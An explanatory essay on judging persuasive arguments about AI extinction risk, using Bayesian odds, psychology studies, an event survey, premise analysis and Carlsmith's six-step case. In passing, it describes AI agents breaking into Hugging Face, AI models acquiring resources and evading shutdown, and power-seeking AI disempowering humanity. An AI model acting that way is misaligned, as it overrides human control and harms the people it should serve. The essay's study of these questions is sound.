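A woman who thinks there is a 10% chance that a sufficiently capable AI would kill everybody goes to hear a good speaker argue that it would. He explains that developers grow their systems without understanding them, and she leaves convinced. Her estimate should probably go up, but the right amount depends on how likely a talk this good was to convince her if its conclusion were false, which she may never have considered.

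### What being convinced is worth

The arithmetic is the same as for the mechanic and the gearbox, except that the evidence is her own conviction instead of the mechanic's report. She starts at odds of 1 to 9 that the conclusion is true. Suppose that talks of this quality convince 90% of listeners when the conclusion is true and 60% when it is false. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so her odds rise to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. If such talks convinced only 10% of listeners when the conclusion was false, the ratio would be 9 and her odds would rise to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%.

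Counting gives the same answer. The table assumes that she hears equally good talks for 1,000 different claims, of which 100 are true.

| | Talks convince 60% of hearers when false | Talks convince 10% of hearers when false |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that convince her, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| False claims that convince her, out of 900 | 540 | 90 |
| Share of the convincing claims that are true | 90 of 630, about 14% | 90 of 180, or 50% |

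A reader may feel equally certain about a persuasive argument whether its conclusion is true or false. To tell which it is, she would have to know how she reacts to persuasive arguments for false conclusions, and she can't learn that by thinking harder about this one.

Persuasiveness doesn't show that a claim is false, either. Even in the worse column, her estimate rises from 10% to 14%, and it would fall only if false claims of this type convinced people more often than true ones. The case that smoking causes cancer is both persuasive and correct. She would learn more if a talk of this quality failed to persuade her. In the first column, 10 true claims and 360 false ones leave her unconvinced, so her estimate would drop below 3%.

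Several weak arguments can add up. Three arguments with a ratio of 1.5 each would take her from 10% to about 27% if they are independent. Hearing one argument from three speakers should raise her estimate little more than hearing it once, though it may well feel like more evidence.

Philosophers and psychologists have described several ways people become convinced of things that aren't true. Each of these ways raises the figure that was 60% in the example.

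### The feeling of having understood

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated something enough. They keep going while they are confused and stop when things seem clear. He doesn't attribute this to laziness, since nobody has time to investigate every question fully and everyone needs a rough way to decide when to move on. But people can feel that something is clear without understanding it, and if they stop there, they won't find its flaws.

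Nguyen then asks how somebody could produce the feeling artificially. People who understand a subject can sort new cases into categories, see how facts connect, come up with explanations quickly and pass them on, so a system of ideas that makes all this feel easy will feel like understanding. Anyone who builds such a system without caring whether it is true has an advantage, because he can make it as simple as he likes. The system only has to hold up until its hearers stop checking. One of Nguyen's examples is a Flat Earth film-maker who told CNN that life and the universe had become "more manageable" since he adopted the theory.

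The AI frameworks in the previous section have the same attractions. Someone who has just learned to see AI as "grown, not crafted" can explain why chatbots misbehave, why their makers can't fix them properly and why the next model is worrying. Someone who has just learned to see AI as "normal technology" can explain why a startling test result changed nothing at her office. Neither person is necessarily being manipulated. Nguyen allows that sincere people can create misleadingly clear systems by accident, and a framework could be this satisfying because it is right.

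He presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The best evidence he cites concerns only how easily people process a statement. People are more likely to believe a statement when they have met it before, or when it is in a more legible font. He also cites an analysis by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that relying on this ease works well for people who encounter more true statements than false ones. It is unclear whether most people encounter more true statements than false ones in what they read about AI.

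People discover that some false impressions of clarity are mistaken when a theory fails in practice. Nguyen points out that if a theory of bridge-building is wrong, the bridges fall down, but that laypeople have no comparable test for many scientific claims. They also lack such a test for claims about superintelligence.

People also overrate how well they understand things in general. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood the way 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations for four of the items, and afterward they rated their understanding lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities,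 or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One likely reason is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and wants to know which button to press. Most people know what a chatbot does, so they may feel that they roughly know how it works and that a phrase is enough to explain the rest. Hearing an explanation may add to this overconfidence. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding of a subject just after someone has explained it to them. Getting the explanation from a chatbot might not help, since *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily look up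 or ask an AI.

Researchers have found the illusion in expert adults as well as novices. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) called laypeople's explanations "remarkably coarse" but added that professional scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also argues that the problem may affect science.

The experiment suggests that the woman could test her understanding after the talk by trying to write down each step between "engineers adjust random numbers until the output improves" and "everybody dies". Even practice on another subject might help, because *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If she gets stuck, she has learned that she was more convinced than her understanding justified. This doesn't show that the argument has a gap, because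 the speaker may know the missing step.

### Detail and loveliness

Forecasts about AI often come as stories, and a story needs details. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in a famous experiment that details can make something seem more probable when they must make it less so. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then had to say how probable various statements about her were, including these two:

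- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

According to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, 85% ranked the second statement as more probable. When participants rated each statement from 1 to 9 instead, 82% still made this mistake, and the average ratings were 5.6 for the feminist bank teller and 3.5 for the bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be the more probable one. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* gives the rule:

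P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, if she is a teller)

If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and a 90% chance of being a feminist if she is one, the chance that she is both is 4.5%. The description fits the feminist part so well that people overlook the need to multiply. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* reports that people often do something more like averaging, and any average of 5% and 90% is higher than 5%.

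Psychologists disagree about what the result means. Lewinski (2015), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, notes that others dispute that such errors show people are irrational. Someone who takes "more probable" to mean "a better fit with the description" has given a sensible answer to a different question. Still, the effect appears across many populations and kinds of task, and a reader of AI scenarios could easily make the same substitution.

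Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less probable. For example, the claim that an AI system will cause a catastrophe before 2040 is more probable than a story in which a company racing a foreign rival skips its safety tests, and its system copies itself to rented servers, pays for them by fraud and then causes that catastrophe. The same is true of a reassuring story in which a minor accident alarms the public, legislators pass sensible rules and companies build safer systems. A detailed scenario can still be useful evidence for the shorter claim if it shows a reader a route to catastrophe that she had wrongly thought impossible. She should then raise her estimate of catastrophe in general, but keep her estimate of the particular story below it.

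In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton similarly distinguishes the likeliest explanation, which the evidence best supports, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were true. One of his examples is the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which is very likely to be true but explains almost nothing. Conspiracy theories are unlikely, but if true they would explain many separate events with a single cause.

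Lipton thought that loveliness is often a guide to likeliness, and that scientists rightly use it as one. But scientists also test the explanations they like. Nguyen reports the philosopher J.D. Trout's view that researchers recognise a good explanation by its successful predictions and should largely ignore the pleasant feeling of understanding. Nguyen objects that people who must decide this week can't always wait for the predictions. The woman at the talk is in that position. She can appreciate how much the speaker's theory would explain, but she hasn't seen any of its predictions succeed or fail.

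### Hearing only one side

People who have heard only one side of a case often don't notice that the other side is missing. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested this with 1,261 Americans, who read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. All the participants read the same neutral fact. A control group also read three arguments for merging and three for staying separate. About half of the other participants read only the arguments for merging, and the rest read only those for staying separate.

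In the control group, which read all the arguments, 55% recommended merging. That rose to about 88% among people who read only the arguments for merging, and fell to about 23% among those who read only the arguments against. Both one-sided groups considered their information just as adequate as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident that they had chosen well, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for the control group.

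Half of the one-sided readers then received the missing arguments. The researchers had expected them to stick to their first opinions, and about two thirds did. But enough switched that, as a group, they now recommended merging about as often as the control group. Their average confidence also fell, from 71 to 67. A second article that took only a few minutes to read undid most of the harm, which is encouraging. A debate could do the same if both sides argue well. But the school was fictional, and nobody's reputation or friendships depended on the answer. People who have argued about AI in public for years would presumably be harder to persuade.

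Perhaps the most useful result for a layperson is that the people who felt surest in this experiment were those who had heard less, though it is natural to feel surer after a talk.

### A survey at a Harvard book event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of how a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* affected its audience's opinions about AI. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

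Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The average estimate (taking the midpoint of each range) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 people (61%) didn't change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

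| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale across the whole group, and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little, the largest increase of any group. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less confident and none became more confident. In a separate survey, short readings on the subject also barely changed AI experts' views.

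One explanation for this pattern is that the newcomers had fewer objections ready, so a skilled speaker could have convinced them of many claims, true or false. Another is that the newcomers learned something, while the more familiar people had already taken the arguments into account. But if familiarity with the arguments had raised people's estimates earlier, the familiar groups should have started with higher ones, and Kestin and Soares found that all the groups started at about the same level. This doesn't rule out the second explanation, because newcomers who spend an evening on a book with that title may have been unusually worried to begin with.

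The survey has other limits, several of which are acknowledged in the paper. The audience was self-selected, and its average starting estimate was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped they would. Soares, the speaker, wrote the study with the moderator.

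Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but Gehlbach and colleagues' readers who saw only one side were confident too. Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimates. The ratio compares two hypotheses about the audience, that people tended to move up and that they were equally likely to move either way. It shows that the event changed minds, though a hasty reader could mistake it for evidence about extinction.

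Nobody could have measured whether anyone became more accurate, because the true probability is in dispute. For the woman's calculation, the survey gives a rough idea of how often such an event persuades newcomers in the world as it is, but the likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often it would persuade them if Soares were wrong. A useful comparison would have been an equally gifted speaker arguing the opposite to a similar audience. If that speaker had lowered the newcomers' estimates by 12 points, the original rise would mostly reflect how easily newcomers are persuaded.

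### Persuasion by AI systems

AI can now also write a persuasive argument for either side on demand. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

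The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

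The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, averaging about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The researchers can't say why making more claims is persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may simply look like a strong case.

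They found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to the listener's sense that the other party had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If people respond to false claims about as readily as to true ones, then being persuaded by a large number of claims is very weak evidence that the claims are true.

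None of the ten issues was a forecast of what AI will do, and the participants were paid volunteers exchanging messages with strangers. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The Harvard survey ended with the event, so it can't show whether its newcomers also returned to their earlier views.

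### "Just autocomplete" and "all hype"

The worked example so far has been an alarming claim, but every mechanism in this section can also make a reassuring claim convincing. In the school experiment, people who read only the case for staying were swayed about as much as those who read only the case for moving.

The statement that a language model is "just autocomplete" is partly true, because these models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It also gives an immediate feeling of understanding, since most people have seen a phone suggest the next word, and it seems to explain why chatbots make things up. But the fact about prediction would be equally true of a model that could break into a bank's computers and of one that couldn't. The word "just" makes the statement reassuring, and justifying that reassurance requires evidence about what systems that predict text can and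 can't do.

An explanation that would fit any event equally well gains no support from the events it fits. The view that AI risk is "all hype" is satisfying partly because it can explain so much. Companies do have reasons to make their products sound powerful, so someone who holds this view can dismiss a frightening announcement or an impressive test result as marketing, and can say that an employee who resigns in alarm was taken in by it. No fact then counts against the view. Nguyen describes the same feature in echo chambers, whose members have a ready explanation for anybody who disagrees. Alarmed people have their own version, in which every sceptic is either in denial or paid by the industry. Both explanations are sometimes correct, since some warnings are marketing and some sceptics do have money at stake.

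The same arithmetic applies to arguments that dismiss the risk. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will escape human control, then reads a witty column that dismisses the idea and is convinced. If columns this good convince 80% of readers when the danger is unreal and 60% when it is real, the likelihood ratio for the danger is 60/80, or 0.75. His odds fall from 1:4 to 0.75:4, which is a probability of about 16%. He has reason to worry slightly less. If he stops thinking about the subject altogether, he has overreacted to a persuasive argument, as has someone who leaves a lecture certain of doom.

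### Declining to be argued into things

Perhaps people should refuse to act on arguments that they can't check. The psychiatrist and blogger who writes as Scott Alexander defended this policy in a 2013 essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he republished in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in books such as *Ages in Chaos*. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him as well, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

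He got out of this by reading other cranks, several of whom were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted each other. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since some of these writers had to be wrong and all of them had persuaded him, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors. If false arguments sound as good to him as true ones, he writes, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way". In the terms used above, his likelihood ratio is 1, so he should keep the opinion he started with.

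Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and reserves the policy for fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks that for most people, most of the time, acting on every argument they can't answer would be a disaster, because any clever salesman or politician could talk them into anything. A layperson would be following his advice if she kept saving for retirement because she couldn't check the reasoning behind a claim that AI makes it pointless.

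Alexander accepts that the policy makes people dismiss good new arguments as well as bad ones. He says that people who never learn it are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. The policy also protects whatever already sounds normal, and he notes that in some circles the strange-sounding belief is that astrology doesn't work. One of his readers added the example of compulsory sterilisation. Educated people had persuasive arguments for it at the time, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1927 with a single dissent.

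The policy also works less well for AI because the experts disagree. Alexander could defer to the archaeologists because they broadly agreed. A layperson who ignores all arguments about AI risk and looks for the field's settled opinion will find Bengio and LeCun contradicting each other. She is left with her earlier view, which may have come from a film or a friend and is no better supported than the arguments she ignored.

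His reasoning also depends on a ratio of exactly 1. That may be about right for a reader of Velikovsky, but people who can follow part of an argument are probably a little harder to convince of false conclusions than of true ones. With a ratio of 1.5, the woman at the talk moves from 10% to 14%. That increase is too small to justify leaving her job or emptying her pension, but when the claim is about everyone dying, it is a good reason to spend another evening on the best reply she can find.

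## Breaking an expert claim into its premises

The woman who went to the talk has now also read the best reply to it. Each persuaded her at the time, so she can't choose between them by how convincing they felt. She will get further by splitting each argument into its premises, the statements it relies on. She can check some of these herself, and she may find that the two sides agree on more than she expected.

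### Five types of premise

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, sort premises into five types. An argument for Amodei's botnet warning might contain one of each:

- A definition says what a word covers, such as how many machines a swarm would have to control before it had "taken over" the internet.
- A current fact describes how things are or were. For instance, AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.
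- A forecast describes how things will be without explaining why, such as that next year's agents will get into well-defended networks.
- A causal claim says that one thing produces, prevents or changes another. Here it might be that every hijacked machine gives the swarm more computing power for hijacking others.
- A value judgement says that something is good or bad, for example that damage on this scale would justify slowing AI development.

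Knowing what type of premise people disagree about helps because they resolve each type differently. They can look up a current fact. Two people who mean different things by "taken over" can agree on a definition, and may then have nothing left to argue about. Researchers can test some causal claims, and people can check forecasts against what later happens. No measurement will show how much damage is too much, so people who disagree about that have to bargain or vote.

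Speakers leave out many of their premises. Someone who infers a takeover of the internet from the Hugging Face break-in needs a further premise, roughly that much of the internet is no harder to break into than Hugging Face was. A listener can find such a gap by asking what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow. She can then imagine that the missing premise is false, and if the argument fails, the speaker needs that premise. She should supply the most modest premise that makes the conclusion follow. "Every computer is defenceless" would also fill this gap, but if she refuted it, she would be refuting a claim that nobody had made.

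An expert claim can also rest on an unstated forecast. Ezra Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, observes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter for policy, but hardly any of them say what figure they are starting from.

### What podcast guests leave unsaid

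Koçak and colleagues applied their five types to episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and technology executives. Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third merged the summaries. The three models then used the same process to extract each conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones.

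They kept 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. The median chain of reasoning had 5 premises, and the longest had 15. Guests left at least one premise unstated for 76% of the conclusions. They nearly always stated their facts and forecasts but often left out their definitions and values, perhaps because these seemed obvious to them.

The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They called a disagreement a root if it would remain after the two speakers settled their other disagreements. The table shows the results for existential risk. The figures for definitions in the last two columns are what remains after subtracting the other types.

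| Type of premise | Left unstated, all topics | Share of premises, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causal claim | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Value judgement | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 39.7% | about 5.5% | about 4% |

If people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it, current facts would account for about 39% of the root disagreements. The actual share is half that, while causal claims and forecasts together account for two thirds. News of what an AI system did last month may therefore not help resolve the dispute unless somebody can say which causal claim or forecast it bears on.

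Other disputes about AI have a different mix of roots. In the dispute about jobs, forecasts alone made up 48% of them. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the dispute about AI companions, although that sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman valued human company more than the reductions in loneliness that Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of a companion app, had measured. He didn't contest those reductions, so better measurements wouldn't have changed his mind.

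The reliability of these percentages depends on how well language models do this job. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains from 30 of the summaries. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 chains without reservation. In an earlier version, they had reservations about 11 of 109. That is a good result, but they checked the chains against summaries that language models had also written, so they couldn't have caught a mistake in a summary. They also checked only the extraction. For finding and classifying disagreements, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with each other, which doesn't rule out mistakes that the models share.

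The unstated premises are the least certain part of the analysis. The models supplied them on the assumption that each guest was reasoning coherently, so they would have added a sensible missing step even where a guest had simply jumped to a conclusion. A critic could also say that the study underestimates conflicts over values because speakers so often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues answer that the models recovered many of these unstated values, and that months of direct discussion between opponents, in the collaboration described below, also revealed more causal and predictive disagreements than moral ones.

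They acknowledge that the scheme also lacks a separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence, which they filed under values. Khlaaf's objection to Hubinger's 10% is a disagreement of this kind, and it would be a mistake to read it as a rival forecast.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

One of the pairs is LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are near opposite ends of the range of opinion. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks from rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and AI-driven persuasion, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. The table shows the types that Koçak and colleagues report, and the last column adds who could check each premise.

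| LeCun's premise | Type | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will emerge gradually | Forecast | Nobody yet |
| People who fear doom wrongly assume that it will arrive in a single event | Current fact | A layperson can read what they assume |
| Gradual progress lets developers add guardrails at each level | Causal | Specialists for today's systems, nobody yet for superintelligence |
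| Many groups will build AI, so people can use good systems against rogue ones | Causal | Nobody yet at this scale |
| Social species have an inborn desire to dominate, but people have little incentive to give AI one | Current fact | A layperson, in part |
| "Objective-driven" AI can include rules such as obeying humans, which language models can't include in the same way | Current fact | Specialists |
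| Engineers made turbojets safe by refining them for decades, without a general safety principle | Current fact | A layperson, from histories of aviation |
| Better AI is more controllable, and so safer | Causal | Specialists for today's systems |
| Language models add little to what libraries and search engines offer a designer of bioweapons | Current fact | Specialists, again for each new model |
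| Building such weapons takes practical expertise that a language model can't provide | Current fact | Specialists, again for each new model |
| Even states don't use bioweapons, because of bans and the danger to their own people | Current fact | A layperson can look up the bans, historians can judge the motives |
| An AI that tries to persuade someone will face that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart | Forecast | Nobody yet |
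| The assistant will block the attack like a spam filter | Causal | Nobody yet |
| Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | Current fact | A layperson, by looking for exceptions |
| AI breakthroughs will spread quickly, so nobody will keep a decisive lead | Causal | A layperson can see how fast rivals catch up now |

The premises that a layperson can check are mostly about history. Even if they are all true, they don't settle much, because the step from turbojets to superintelligence depends on premises that nobody can check yet. The premise about an inborn desire to dominate could also be true without removing the main worry, since instrumental convergence would give a system reasons to seek power without any such desire. If language models can't include rules such as obeying humans in the way LeCun describes, the premise about "objective-driven" AI gives no reassurance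 about them.

Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, like building a perpetual motion machine. Anybody can look up that perpetual motion is impossible, but for the comparison to hold, he has to show that something rules out permanently safe AI as firmly as physics rules out perpetual motion.

His main support is that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made, with no bugs, and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. The models supplied an unstated premise, that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Most people who have installed a security update will readily believe this. A layperson would need specialists to judge two other premises. One is that formal verification, the mathematical checking of a program against a specification, never reaches complete certainty.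 The other is that a system able to rewrite itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee covers them. Nobody can yet check his forecast that AI systems will keep improving until they modify themselves. His last premise, that existential risks allow no second chance, is close to true by definition, but it doesn't show that failures of AI will be existential.

These premises establish at most that nobody can guarantee safety forever. To conclude that control is unsolvable, Yampolskiy also needs the premise, which the models did not list, that control without a guarantee will sooner or later fail disastrously. People fly even though nobody can guarantee that an aeroplane won't crash. He could fairly reply that after a crash there are engineers left to improve the design, but LeCun could accept this and still expect the early failures of AI to be small enough to learn from.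 Much of what they said is therefore compatible, because a risk can be manageable in LeCun's sense even if nobody can prove that it is zero.

Koçak and colleagues found seven disagreements in this pair, of which three are roots:

- Will capability arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could good AI systems contain rogue ones, so that people recover from a failure?
- Does the historical pattern of countermeasures hold for dangers that allow no recovery?

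In the models' analysis, the other four would disappear if the two men agreed about gradual progress. That seems too simple, because Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be gradual and still deny that anyone can verify an AI system's obedience. But the three questions are a better guide for a reader than the choice between an optimist and a pessimist, and every new model provides some evidence about whether progress is gradual.

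### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

LeCun and Yampolskiy weren't talking to each other in these interviews. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration on the question, a study in which people on opposing sides work together to locate or test their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

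The 22 participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the other two were experts on AI risk. Everyone in the concerned group was an expert on AI risk. The researchers found them through the wider effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, both groups read, forecast and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

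At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Even the fall from 25% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments in some cases. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

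The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. Small changes of belief are also common in other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them and found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

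The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the main claim. They looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030. To measure how useful a question was, the researchers asked people how likely each answer was and what they would then believe. Suppose somebody puts the risk at 25%, and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, she will go up to 29.7%. These figures have to average back to her present estimate:

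0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged to less, she would already expect to become less worried, and should lower her estimate now. A layperson can ask an expert the same two questions, and learns something if the expert can't answer them.

A question can sound relevant to a forecast even if its answer would not change the forecast, in which case it is not a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a set of public data files, includes the example of a forecaster called Eve. She thinks there is a 3% chance of doom and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Her estimate of doom would still be 3% after such an attack, so the question has no value as a crux for her.

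The best question for bringing the two groups closer together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find before 2030 that a model could operate on its own, acquire resources and avoid people's attempts to shut it down. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5%. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would have changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think participants are more likely to take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence than to simply conform.

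So most of the gap concerned events after 2030. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also started from different general views. Sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

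The gap between the two groups depended heavily on the wording of the question. The question about 2100 counted only extinction, or a collapse that would keep the world population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. On that question, the concerned group's median was more than a hundred times the sceptics'. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as large falls in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The study had only 22 participants, and because of how they were recruited, these numbers don't represent experts in general. They do show that two people can disagree widely about "AI catastrophe by 2100" and still fairly closely agree on whether AI is dangerous.

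### Multiplying the steps

The two groups also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave them some weight, while the sceptics doubted they were much use for forecasting. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, is a well-known argument of this type. Carlsmith divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

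| By 2070 | His probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power over people would serve them | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
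| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% in the fifth row is his estimate for a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. For the world as it was in 2021, the figure would be much lower. People who multiply probabilities often estimate each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

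When the argument is written out like this, a reader can see where she disagrees and how much it matters. If she gives the third premise 80%, the result doubles to about 10%. If she is instead certain of the last premise, the result rises by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The last premise is also partly a value judgement, because somebody who expected AI systems to create a good future might not call humanity's loss of power a catastrophe. Carlsmith doesn't rely on a sudden leap in capability, so LeCun's premise about what worried people assume isn't true of all of them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) relates Carlsmith's premises to separate claims that are easier to compare with evidence, such as the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

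Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, not which premises he had changed his mind about. He never claimed much precision. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

Such a wide range is normal when people multiply uncertain figures. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. With two such dice, the chance of rolling two stars is between 1/36 and 16/36, or about 3% and 44%. Multiplying two best guesses would give a single number that doesn't show this range.

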